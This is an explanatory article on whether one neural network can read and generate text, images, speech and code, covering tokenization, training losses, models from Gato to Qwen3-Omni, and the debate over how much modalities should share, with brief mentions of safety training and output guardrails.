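# Whether one model architecture can serve text, images, speech and code, and what unified models mean for safety

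## What it means for text, images, speech and code to share one model

A unified multimodal model is a single neural network that both takes in and produces more than one kind of data. Each kind, such as text, images, speech or video, is called a modality. Code is a form of text, though people often count it separately because programming is a skill of its own. Until recently, engineers designed a separate network for each task, such as transcribing speech, labeling photographs or translating. Large developers now use one network for several of these tasks and call it "omni" or "natively multimodal". Those terms cover at least four different designs, ranging from separate networks that resemble one another to one set of weights that does everything.

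### The parts of a model

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The architecture is the layout of the calculation. Two networks can have the same architecture but different weights, like two copies of a form filled in with different answers.

Most current language models use the transformer architecture. Software splits the data into tokens, such as pieces of words, patches of images or short slices of sound. The transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each vector with information from other relevant tokens, so the vector for "bank" is different near "river" than near "loan".

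Training usually consists of next-token prediction. The network sees the start of a sequence and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models*, a survey of the field, write the probability of a whole sequence as a product of these single steps:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}; \theta)$$

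Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $N$ is the length of the sequence and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the sum of $-\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}; \theta)$ over the sequence. If the network gave the true next token a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.1 to the sum; if it gave 0.01, the step adds about 4.6. To write, the network picks a token from its predictions, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The case for a single model starts from the fact that the formula applies to any data that software can turn into a sequence of tokens, not only to words.

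Zhao and colleagues divide a typical unified model into three components. Encoders turn raw pixels or sound into vectors that the network can use. The backbone, usually a transformer, is the main network that processes all the tokens. Decoders turn the backbone's output back into pixels or sound.

After this main training run, a network will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers therefore add safety training, a later round that teaches it to refuse harmful requests and follow their rules. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes how the company trained GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, to refuse to identify a person by voice while still naming the source of a famous quotation. On the company's own test, correct refusals rose from 83% to 98% and correct answers about quotations from 70% to 83%. OpenAI also added guardrails, which are filters separate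 from the network. One compares the voice in the output with a list of approved voices and cuts the audio off if it matches none of them.

### Four degrees of sharing

1. The same type of network serves every modality, with different weights for each. OpenAI's GPT-3 writes text and its Whisper transcribes speech; the Diffusion Transformer generates images. All three are transformers, and they have no weights in common. A developer can join such models into a pipeline, in which the output of one becomes the input of the next.

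2. A language model gains added encoders, an arrangement known as late fusion. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal is an example. As *Omni-Persona* (2026) describes it, small sets of extra weights for vision and for speech attach to a frozen language model, Phi-4-Mini; "frozen" means that training leaves the original weights alone. The combined model accepts text, images and audio, but *OmniVox* (2025) lists text as its only output.

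3. One set of weights learns from all the modalities from the start. DeepMind's Gato, which Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, introduced, learned from text, images and the movements of robots and game characters in a single training run. It looks at images but cannot make them.

4. One set of weights also generates all the modalities. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Baidu that learned text, vision and audio from scratch in one backbone, for understanding and generation alike.

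Level 3 adds a requirement about how a model was made, while level 4 adds one about what it can do, so a model can have the abilities of level 4 without having been made in the way level 3 requires. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) defines unification as a learning process that turns an existing model, usually one built from a language model, into one that both understands and generates. Many of the unified systems in Zhao and colleagues' catalogue fit this description, with a ready-made language model such as Qwen2.5 or DeepSeek-LLM as the backbone.

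Researchers define "native" multimodal models differently. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) counts early fusion and mid-fusion as native but excludes late fusion. In early fusion, every modality enters one transformer as tokens at the first layer. In mid-fusion, encoders feed their outputs into the backbone's intermediate layers. DeepMind's Flamingo is hard to classify. According to Zhao and colleagues, it feeds the output of a pretrained vision encoder into a frozen language model through extra attention layers. This resembles mid-fusion, but vision was added to a language model that had already been trained.

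The term "unified" is used even more loosely. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), a test suite for such models, describes three kinds of system that go by the name. Some have weights trained jointly for understanding and generation. Others combine modules that were never trained together. The rest are separate models, often proprietary, that call one another as tools, and the benchmark analyses these separately because they had no unified training. A user who gets a picture from a typed request can't easily tell which kind of system produced it.

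### Why code came free and images did not

Code reached the highest level of sharing with text with almost no extra work, because a program is already a string of characters. The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, works on programs too, so a language model can read and write them with no encoder or decoder. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes how OpenAI made Codex, an early programming model, by training GPT models of up to 12 billion weights further on code. OpenAI kept GPT-3's tokenizer and changed only its vocabulary, adding tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths. Programs contain many long runs of spaces, which the old vocabulary encoded inefficiently, and the new tokens reduced the number needed by about 30%. Later vocabularies followed the same approach. In *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation*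 (2024), one short Python snippet takes 52 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer and 40 with GPT-4's.

Code required no change to the architecture. OpenAI expected Codex to program better if it started from a model already trained on English text. Starting that way helped Codex learn faster, but it ended up no better than when trained from scratch. OpenAI suggests this may be because the code dataset was so large.

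Images have no ready-made units like the letters in text. A colour photograph 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers, each of which means almost nothing on its own. Early image generators predicted pixels one at a time, which Zhao and colleagues say took a lot of computation. An encoder shortens the sequence. Gato's encoder divides an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which would turn that photograph into 196 vectors.

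This is enough for a model to read images, but not to generate them. A language model chooses its next token from a finite list, and no such list exists for patches of a photograph. One solution is vector quantisation, in which engineers train an encoder and a decoder together to build a codebook, a fixed set of numbered patterns. The encoder replaces each patch with the number of the closest pattern, the backbone learns to predict those numbers as it predicts words, and the decoder turns them into pixels. Replacing patches with the closest pattern loses detail, so some designs keep continuous values instead.

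Sound raises the same difficulty because a recording is a wave with no marked boundaries between words. AnyGPT, a 2024 model in Zhao and colleagues' catalogue, has separate tokenizers for images, speech and music in addition to its text tokenizer.

Even with the right components, the modalities do not all fit equally well into one model. *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), OpenAI's launch post, demonstrates the generator with a picture of a whiteboard. The board proposes modeling text, pixels and sound with "one big autoregressive transformer", meaning one that predicts each token from the ones before it. The drawbacks listed on the board include "varying bit-rate across modalities" and computation that does not adapt. A word and a patch of blank sky carry very different amounts of information, yet the transformer uses the same amount of computation on both. This engineering problem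 is real, though a whiteboard in a promotional image is weak evidence of how OpenAI built its product.

### From 2017 to 2024

*One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, 2017), an early attempt from Google, trained one network on eight datasets at once, covering speech recognition, image labelling, image captioning, grammatical parsing and four directions of translation. All eight tasks shared a central body, while four small, separate "modality nets", for language, images, audio and categories, converted data into and out of the body's format. The body combined components from different fields because the transformer was not yet the standard choice. The network could take speech and images as input, but it could produce only text and category labels.

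It also fell well short of the specialists. On ImageNet, a test of image labelling, its five best guesses included the right label 86% of the time, against 95% for the best system of the day. Its English–French translations scored 30.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 40.5 for the best system. Kaiser and colleagues had done little tuning and expected the gap to shrink. A comparison with single-task versions of the same network was more encouraging. Joint training made almost no difference where data were plentiful but helped where they were scarce, with accuracy on speech rising from 23% to 41%. This comparison may overstate the benefit of joint training, because the joint network had 240 expert sub-networks and the single-task versions had 60.

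Gato followed in 2022, with a single transformer as the whole body of the model. It had 1.2 billion weights, which was small for a language model even then, and learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning photographs, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Its text data included code. Reed and colleagues found that on more than 450 of the tasks it scored at least half as well as an expert, usually a specialist system that had supplied the training examples. Gato was moderately good at many tasks, but specialist systems still outperformed it on Atari.

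Gato had no speech data, and its inability to draw follows from one term in its training formula:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{l} m(l)\,\log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1})$$

Gato's training objective is next-token prediction with a mask, $m(l)$, which equals 1 when token $s_l$ belongs to text or to an action and 0 when it belongs to an image. Gato therefore received image patches as context but was not trained to predict them. For a model of this type to generate a modality as well as read it, training must count that modality's tokens in the loss, and a decoder must turn them back into something visible.

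Meta's Chameleon, from 2024, handles text and images with one backbone. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, Chameleon converts images into codebook tokens, trains on text and image tokens with a single next-token objective, and can alternate text and images in one answer. It did not include speech, and its image tokenizer was still a separate component, trained beforehand to compress and reconstruct images.

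OpenAI's GPT-4o, announced in May 2024, added sound. OpenAI's previous voice feature used three models in sequence: one transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered in text, and another read the answer aloud. *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) reports that replies took 5.4 seconds on average when GPT-4 wrote the answer, and that the language model received only a transcript, which left out tone of voice and background noise. OpenAI says GPT-4o replaced the three models with a single network that processes all inputs and outputs, and cut the average delay to 0.32 seconds.

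The released product was less unified than the announcement suggested. At launch, the public could send text and images but receive only text. GPT-4o's own image generator arrived ten months later, in March 2025, when OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) described it as embedded deep in the model's architecture. Developers who wanted audio had to use a separate access point, which *OmniVox* describes as the audio checkpoint, or saved version, of GPT-4o. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of how much of the network these versions share. The company has also not moved steadily towards one model. *One Model Talks Another One Thinks* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI replaced the single-model voice mode with voice models that pass harder questions to GPT-5.5.

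The old pipeline produced a written transcript between stages, where a text filter could check it. A network like GPT-4o, which goes directly from sound to sound, need not produce one, and OpenAI ran its existing moderation filter over transcriptions of the audio. The history from 2017 to 2024 leaves open whether one network can handle text, images, speech and code as well as specialist models do and, if it can, what changes for safety when the same weights handle all of them.

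## How one network reads and writes several modalities

To make a transformer handle images and sound as well as text, a developer has to decide how to turn each into vectors and what the network should predict about them in training. Four main designs have resulted. They partly overlap, because some are distinguished by what goes into the network and others by what it learns to predict.

### One list of tokens for everything

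The simplest design adds image codes to a language model's vocabulary. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes a model of this kind with 34 billion weights, built by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its vocabulary of 282,926 entries contains 151,854 pieces of text and 131,072 image codes. A separate tokenizer produces one code for every square of 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture 1,024 pixels on each side becomes 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens. The backbone predicts these codes one after another. Emu3.5 can generate images because its training loss includes image tokens, which Gato's loss left out.

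Each code holds far less information than the square of pixels it represents. The list has 131,072 ($2^{17}$) entries, so a code carries at most 17 bits, while the square holds 6,144 bits (256 pixels, three colours, eight bits each). Much of that is repetition, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, but the codes also lose fine detail. The academy therefore offers an optional second decoder, based on diffusion, which starts from the same codes and does better on faces and lettering. It has to fill in plausible detail because the codes no longer contain the original detail.

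Images take up far more tokens than their captions, so the academy halves the loss on image tokens to keep them from dominating training. Generating an image is also slow, because each of its 4,096 tokens needs its own pass through the network. A short extra round of training teaches Emu3.5 to predict an image's tokens in parallel, which makes image generation about twenty times faster. The model still generates text one token at a time.

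Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AR-Omni*, extended the scheme to speech in a model with 7 billion weights. Their vocabulary joins three lists, for text, speech and images, and marker tokens show where a stretch of speech or an image begins and ends. One second of speech takes 40 tokens. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\bigl[-\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}; \theta)\bigr] + \lambda_{\text{perc}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{perc}}$$

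This is the ordinary next-token loss with a weight, $w_i$, on each token, plus a second term scaled by $\lambda_{\text{perc}}$. Cheng and colleagues raise the weight on the text when the task is to transcribe speech or caption an image, because the many speech or image tokens would otherwise outweigh a short answer in the loss.

The second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{perc}}$, deals with a weakness of codebooks. Ordinary next-token prediction penalises every wrong code by the same rule, even one that stands for almost the same shade of blue as the correct code. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{perc}}$ measures the distance between the network's internal vector and a stored vector for the correct code, so it penalises a near miss less than a large error. AR-Omni's image decoder has only 41 million weights, against about 900 million for the diffusion decoders in several comparable models, so the backbone does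 nearly all the work of generating the image.

### Text by prediction, images out of noise

A developer can also do without the image codebook. *Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly from Meta, trained one transformer with a next-token prediction loss for text and a diffusion loss for images. Diffusion training adds random noise to an image and teaches the network to remove it. Many later models use flow matching, a closely related method with a simpler formula. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used flow matching to train models from scratch on text, images and video. Its text loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$, is the usual next-token loss, the sum of $-\log p$ over the true tokens.

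For an image, a frozen encoder first produces a set of continuous vectors, $z_0$. Training then draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,z_0$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise and at $t=1$ it is the clean image. The path between them is a straight line, and moving along it means changing at the constant rate $z_0 - \epsilon$, which the field calls the velocity. The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and whatever text came before, and has to predict that velocity:

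$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,z_0,\epsilon}\left[\lVert v_\theta(z_t, t, \text{context}) - (z_0 - \epsilon)\rVert^2\right]$$

If one number in the image vectors has a clean value of 0.5 and the noise is −1, then at $t=0.4$ the network receives −0.4 and should predict a rate of 1.5. Moving at that rate for the remaining 0.6 of the path adds 0.9, which gives the clean value of 0.5.

The full loss is a weighted sum of the two, which Tong and colleagues usually set to

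$$\mathcal{L} = 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 3.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}$$

One loss is a log probability and the other is a squared distance. The weights keep training stable when the network learns from both, and the larger weight does not make images three times as important.

To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and takes 25 small steps in the direction of its predicted velocity. A decoder then converts the result to pixels. Zhou and colleagues explain that, within a written answer, the network writes text until it produces the marker that opens an image. The software then adds a block of noise to the sequence, and the result of each denoising step replaces the previous one. When the image is finished, the software adds a closing marker and the network goes back to writing text.

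The two losses need different rules about which tokens may use which. In text, a token may attend only to itself and earlier tokens; otherwise the network could copy the next word during training instead of predicting it. The patches of an image have no such order. They also carry noise, so letting them attend to one another does not give away the answer. The attention mask, a grid of permissions, combines both rules. For the sequence "A", "cat", two image patches and "asleep", it looks like this:

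| Token being updated | "A" | "cat" | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | "asleep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | yes | no | no | no | no |
| "cat" | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Patch 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Patch 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "asleep" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The only difference from an ordinary language model is that patch 1 can use patch 2, which comes after it. When Zhou and colleagues prevented this, image generation got worse.

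The encoder is a separate choice. Many models read images with an encoder trained to capture what a picture shows, and draw them with the help of a second encoder, a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses pixels so that a decoder can restore them. A typical VAE uses 8 numbers to represent an 8-by-8-pixel square, which has 192 colour values. Tong and colleagues use a single encoder of the first kind, SigLIP 2, for both tasks, with a decoder from earlier research that turns its output back into pixels.

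### Filling in hidden tokens

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dynin-Omni*, return to discrete tokens but give up predicting them in order. Their model, from Seoul National University, has about 8 billion weights and a joint vocabulary of 126,080 text tokens, 8,192 image codes and 4,096 speech codes. Training replaces a random share $t$ of the tokens in the answer with a mask symbol, and the network predicts the originals from everything still visible, on both sides of each gap:

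$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_{0,i} \mid x_t)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $x_{0,i}$ is the original token at position $i$, and $x_t$ is the sequence with the tokens at those positions hidden. Dividing by $t$, the share of tokens hidden, keeps examples with more hidden tokens from counting more. In a sequence of 100 tokens, $t = 0.1$ hides about 10 and $t = 0.9$ hides about 90, so without the division the second example would count roughly nine times as much.

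An answer begins as a row of mask tokens. In each round, the network predicts all the masked tokens at once, and the software keeps the most confident predictions and masks the rest again for the next round. The same procedure works for every task. To describe an image, the model keeps the image tokens fixed and starts with the text masked. To generate an image from text, it does the reverse. Kim and colleagues fill in a whole image together, but they divide text and speech into blocks and complete the blocks from first to last. Order matters in a sentence, and this method preserves it between blocks.

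Dynin-Omni also loses information before speech reaches the backbone. Its tokenizer produces 25 tokens a second, which encode the content of the speech but not the speaker's style. For output, the decoder adds one of 24 stored styles, which combine two genders, four emotions and three pitches. A model can therefore process speech directly and still receive little information about how the speaker sounded.

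### Pixels straight into the backbone

All the designs so far depend on a tokenizer or encoder trained beforehand, and the model cannot recover what that component discards. *NEO-unify*, a preview from the Chinese AI company SenseTime and Nanyang Technological University, uses neither a vision encoder nor a VAE. *SenseNova-U1* (2026) applies the approach on a larger scale, and *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) describes the latest version. Two small convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring pixels, shrink the image by factors of 16 and 2, so each square of 32 by 32 pixels becomes one vector. These layers are trained along with the rest of the model.

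This design still combines next-token prediction with flow matching, but it adds the noise directly to the pixels. The network predicts the clean image, and simple arithmetic then gives the velocity. A third loss compares the predicted and true images using features that track visual similarity. During joint training, the loss weights are 0.1 for text, 1 for flow matching and 0.1 for visual similarity.

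SenseNova-U1.5's attention mask has one more restriction than Transfusion's. In Transfusion, text that follows an image in a training example attends to the noisy version of that image. In SenseNova-U1.5, the noisy tokens of an image being generated can attend to the clean text and images before them, but clean tokens can't attend to noisy ones.

A square of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values, and the model's vectors have 4,096 entries, so they have room for all the detail. SenseTime calls the interface "near-lossless" and tested this by using the frozen image-reading part of a 2-billion-weight model to reconstruct photographs. The reconstructions scored 31.56 decibels on PSNR, a measure of how closely pixels match, against 32.65 for a widely used VAE called Flux, which means their squared error was nearly 30% higher. This suggests that a network trained to understand images can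 keep most of their fine detail without a purpose-built encoder.

Image output caused more trouble than input. SenseNova-U1 turned each vector into a square of pixels independently, and the joins between squares became visible at high resolution. The new version passes information between neighbouring squares before setting the final colours.

A model with "no pretrained encoder" can still build on earlier training. SenseNova-U1.5 began with a branch that could already understand images and text. Its developers froze that branch, trained a new image-generation branch alongside it for 465,000 steps, and then trained the two together.

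### Speaking before the text is finished

AR-Omni starts speaking before it has finished its answer, which shortens the user's wait. It puts speech tokens in the same stream as everything else and decodes them a few at a time. It takes 0.88 seconds to generate one second of speech, only slightly faster than real time. Alibaba's Qwen team uses two networks instead. In the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), a large network called the Thinker writes text and a smaller one called the Talker turns it into speech.

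The Talker works in frames of 80 milliseconds. Each frame consists of 16 codes, the first a rough version of the sound and each of the others a correction to the error that remains. With one user sending audio, the first sound takes these steps:

1. The system prepares the last piece of the user's audio, including the encoder's work (72 milliseconds).
2. The Thinker produces its first text token (88 milliseconds).
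3. The Talker predicts the first code of the first frame (57 milliseconds).
4. A small module predicts the other 15 codes (14 milliseconds).
5. A decoder converts the frame into a sound wave (3 milliseconds).

The total time to the first sound is 234 milliseconds. After that, the Thinker generates more text while the Talker converts earlier text to speech. Each 80 milliseconds of sound takes about 38 milliseconds to compute, so the speech continues without gaps. The Qwen team calls these figures theoretical. With six requests at once, its estimate for the first sound rises to 1,172 milliseconds.

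The Talker receives the Thinker's text and also its internal vectors for the user's audio and images. It needs these vectors to preserve a speaker's rhythm and timbre when translating speech. The Qwen team considers text sufficient for the wording of the answer, and passing it as text also lets a safety filter intervene before the Talker speaks.

Whether Qwen3-Omni counts as one model depends on whether one looks at how it is trained or how it is run. The Qwen team trains the parts together and describes them as a cohesive single model. The *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* (2026), which covers software for running such systems, treats Qwen3-Omni as a pipeline of Thinker, Talker and sound decoder. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a tutorial, runs the Thinker without the Talker to produce text directly from audio.

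Even the Talker's codes seem to come from Mimi, a public audio tokenizer from the research lab Kyutai. The Qwen team did not release the encoder that produced the codes for training. In *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker*, Chen (2026) compared the released model with Mimi and found that the model's tables of codes matched Mimi's first 16 codebooks one by one. A tokenizer with the same architecture but different weights did not match at all. Chen's tests identify how the missing encoder behaves but cannot prove that its weights are identical to Mimi's.

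Later versions changed the connection between text and speech. In Qwen3-Omni, text and speech run on two parallel tracks. Because a word can take few or many speech tokens, the tracks can fall out of sync, which leads to skipped words and misread numbers. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a Talker that interleaves text and speech tokens in one stream and never lets the ratio of speech tokens to text tokens exceed the ratio for the whole passage. If a passage has 10 text tokens and 60 speech tokens, the Talker can have produced at most 30 speech tokens by the fifth text token. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), built on the newest generation, keeps the Thinker and Talker. It has encoders for vision and general audio, and adds a third for the direction and distance of sounds.

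### Ways to share only part of the network

A backbone can use different weights for different tokens. Each transformer layer contains attention and a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Developers can use separate sets of weights in either part.

The smallest change is to give each modality its own feed-forward network while sharing attention. Tong and colleagues do this in their standard model, which has one set of feed-forward weights for text and another for images. The model has 2.3 billion weights, but each token uses only 1.5 billion, the same number as in a fully shared version, so the second set takes up memory without adding computation per token.

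A Mixture-of-Transformers separates more of the weights. SenseNova-U1.5 has two branches of 8.2 billion weights each, with their own feed-forward networks, normalisation layers (which keep the vectors in a stable range) and weights for preparing tokens for attention. Tokens from both branches then go through one attention calculation, so information passes between the branches even though their layers share almost no weights. One branch handles text and finished images, and the other handles images that the model is still drawing, so the split does not follow modality. The drawing branch is not used when the model answers a question about a photograph in words.

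In both of these arrangements the type of token fixes its path. A mixture of experts leaves the choice to a learned router, which scores a set of feed-forward networks for each token and uses only the best few:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $x$ is the token's vector, $E_i$ is expert number $i$, $g_i(x)$ is the router's weight for it, and $k$ is the number of experts the token may use. Qwen3-Omni's Thinker has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion for each token. Nothing in the formula mentions modality, so experts may serve text, images or both. Tong and colleagues found that experts came to specialise by modality during training, without any rule requiring it. How much a model with experts really shares is therefore something to measure after training and can't be read off its design.

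### One request, two routes

Suppose someone gives a model a photo of a hand-drawn sketch of a web page for a shop called Siân's Bikes, along with a ten-second recording in which they say, "Build this page for Siân's Bikes, and let *members* see the prices." The stress on "members" means that only members should see them. The model should respond with working code.

In a pipeline, a speech recogniser turns the recording into a transcript of perhaps 25 words. The transcript doesn't record which words the user stressed, so the code may show prices to everyone. The recogniser also has no access to the photograph, so it may spell the name as it sounds, "Sharn's". A second model writes a caption of the sketch. If it works without the transcript, it has no information about what the user wants and may leave out the heading, the position of a button or the size of a box. A language model then writes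 code from the two texts. It can correct some errors, for instance by using "Siân" from the caption instead of "Sharn" from the transcript, but it can't recover information missing from both texts.

A unified model could read images in squares of 32 by 32 pixels, as SenseNova-U1.5 does, and speech at 40 tokens a second, as AR-Omni does. The photograph is 1,024 pixels on each side, so it becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens, and the ten seconds of speech become 10 × 40 = 400. The backbone receives these 1,424 tokens plus a few markers, and every token of code it writes can draw on all of them. It can compare the sound of the name with the letters in the sketch because both are in the same sequence. Code is text, so the model can answer without an image or sound decoder.

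| Handoff | What passes on | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: recording to transcript | About 25 words | Stress, tone, pauses, background sound, the spelling of names |
| Pipeline: photograph to caption | A paragraph of text | Layout, sizes, colours and labels that the caption omits |
| Pipeline: both texts to code | The program | Nothing more, but earlier losses remain |
| Unified: recording to tokens | 400 tokens | Any sound the codebook can't represent; with Dynin-Omni's type of token, most of the speaker's style |
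| Unified: photograph to vectors | 1,024 vectors | Some fine detail; more if a codebook replaces the vectors |
| Unified: tokens to code | The program | Nothing at a handoff, though the network may make poor use of what it has |

The unified route needs more computation to handle the extra information. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. The two texts in the pipeline might come to 200 tokens, while the unified model's 1,424 tokens make about 50 times as many pairs. With Emu3.5's smaller patches, the photograph alone would take 4,096 tokens, and the number of pairs for the whole request would rise about tenfold again. Using large patches and few tokens per second of speech keeps the computation manageable, but the parts that compress the data must then fit more information into each token.

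Qwen3.5-Omni already handles requests like this one. The Qwen team reports that it writes code directly from spoken and visual instructions, an ability the team calls emergent. Its audio encoder produces 6.25 vectors a second, so ten seconds of speech would take about 63 vectors instead of 400 tokens. The encoder learned from 40 million hours of audio paired with machine-made transcripts. That training teaches it to preserve the words but does much less to preserve the stress on "members".

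## Three positions on how much the modalities should share

Even people who understand all of these designs disagree about how much of a model should be shared among text, images and sound. Some want one network to learn and do everything. Others prefer a specialist model for each modality, joined by a pipeline. A third group takes a middle position, sharing one backbone but either giving each modality some weights of its own or letting training decide which weights each one gets.

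### No handoffs

Reka, a San Francisco lab whose founders worked at DeepMind, Meta and Google, makes the bluntest case for full sharing. Its *Rho-1* (2026) presents a model with 19 billion weights, trained from scratch to read and generate text, images and video and to issue commands to robots. Its modalities don't include speech. Reka describes the aim as "collapsing the multimodal stack", where the stack is the usual arrangement in which a central model plans a job and delegates parts of it to specialists. It objects that every handoff adds delay and that each specialist receives a narrow request without its context.

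In Reka's demonstration of Rho-1, a user asks for a picture of a lighthouse, has the model draw a box around the lighthouse, turns the picture into a video, changes the weather in the video to a snowstorm and asks what changed. One network does all five tasks in one growing sequence, so when it adds the snow, it can still draw on the original picture and every earlier request. This is a single recording that the company chose to publish. Even with both videos in context, the model makes an error in its written reasoning about the last question, describing the first video as sunny "with falling snow", although its final answer leaves the snow out.

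Reka also argues that developers can optimise a system without seams end to end. Training traces an error back through every calculation that contributed to it and adjusts each weight a little. The trace stops where one model passes a written caption to another, because the choice of each word is all-or-nothing and can't be adjusted slightly. If the Siân's Bikes pipeline puts a button in the wrong place, ordinary training can correct the model that wrote the code but not the captioner that failed to mention the button.

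SenseTime objects to a different division, the one between the pretrained encoders and the backbone, because the backbone inherits the encoders' limits. It also considers using a single pretrained encoder to both read and draw images a compromise. NEO-unify therefore learns from pixels and forms its own internal representation, so that models can "think natively across modalities" instead of translating between them. SenseTime claims that NEO-unify outperformed Bagel, another unified model, after training on fewer tokens. It also reports strong image editing with the image-reading branch frozen. That branch takes in the original picture and the instructions, so the drawing branch only has to produce the new image. This greatly reduces the number of input image tokens.

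Neither company's model shares everything, however. Reka's diagram of Rho-1 shows an "understanding stream" and a "generation stream" connected by shared attention, and NEO-unify uses a Mixture-of-Transformers with a similar division. Both companies want one system that learns jointly and whose parts never pass work to each other as text. That is a weaker requirement than using one set of weights for every token, which Emu3.5 and AR-Omni come close to doing.

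### Video as the next source of data

Tong and colleagues make a different argument for unified training. They say that good text is close to running out, while visual data is practically endless. They also consider text a "lossy compression of reality", which leaves out much of the physics, geometry and causality that video records. On this argument, a developer who wants models to keep improving should treat images and video as a main source of learning rather than as an accessory to a language model.

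This is a strong argument for training on video, but a separate video model could learn from the same recordings. A single network is better only if training on video improves its performance in other modalities, and in Tong and colleagues' own experiments, visual data did little to improve text performance.

Someone can accept that models should learn from video and still reject how Reka and SenseTime do it. Yann LeCun of New York University, one of the best-known neural network researchers, has objected for years to training networks by having them generate pixels. Much of a video frame can't be predicted from the one before, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. A network that must produce every pixel uses capacity on the leaves or blurs them, and neither helps it predict whether the tree will fall on the road. LeCun would have the network predict an abstract summary of the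 next frame that omits the unpredictable detail.

LeCun is nevertheless one of four people whom Tong and colleagues credit equally as advisers on a study of models that generate images. Advising the study doesn't mean he endorses its approach, but the approach is closer to his position than it looks. The study's backbone predicts SigLIP 2's vectors, which capture what a picture shows, and a decoder produces the pixels. When SigLIP 2 replaced a VAE, the score for how well generated images matched detailed prompts rose from 0.47 to 0.57. Training on raw pixels produced worse images than using SigLIP 2, but came fairly close to it in answering questions about pictures.

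These results support LeCun's preference for abstract targets, but they do not settle whether a network should generate images, because the backbone still has to produce enough detail for a decoder to redraw the scene. His objection applies most directly to NEO-unify, which has no encoder to discard details such as leaves before the network has to predict them.

### Whether models converge without sharing

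The case for sharing also depends on what happens when networks learn from different modalities separately. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that their representations converge. On this view, a photograph and a sentence about the same scene are like two shadows of one object in Plato's cave, and a network that gets better at modelling either should come closer to a model of the object itself. One proposed reason is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, so general models have less room to differ. Another is that larger networks are more likely to be able to learn the best representation.

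To test the idea, they compared which items each model treats as similar. For picture number $i$, take the $k$ pictures whose vectors are closest to its own in a vision model. Then take the picture's caption and find the $k$ closest captions in a language model. The score is the share of items that appear in both sets:

$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{\text{img}}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

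If $k$ is 10 and three of the ten neighbours match, the score is 0.3. The average score over all pictures measures how alike the two models are, even though one has processed only images and the other only text.

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Language models that predicted text better matched vision models more closely on pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Huh and colleagues also cite earlier work that joined a vision model to a language model with a single linear projection, the simplest kind of adapter. The combined model could caption images and answer questions about them. They acknowledge that different senses can carry different information. Touch, for instance, conveys shape but not colour.

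Either side can use this as evidence. If all good models end up with much the same representation, one network could store it once for every modality. But if separate models reach it on their own, there is less need to train them together, and an adapter that takes little compute to train will connect them. Some researchers draw a third conclusion, that language alone is enough because the choice of modality makes no difference.

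Two criticisms from 2026 concern how Huh and colleagues measured convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity scores rise with model size even when the models' representations have no real similarity. For measures that compare the overall layout of two sets of vectors, the score expected by chance grows roughly with $d/n$, the number of entries in each vector divided by the number of examples, so wider models look more alike. Deeper models also tend to score higher, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs of layers, while two with 48 have 2,304, and the highest chance score tends to rise with the number of pairs.

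Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeating the comparison many times, and counting only similarity above the shuffled scores. Most of the convergence in overall layout disappeared. Agreement remained about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are.

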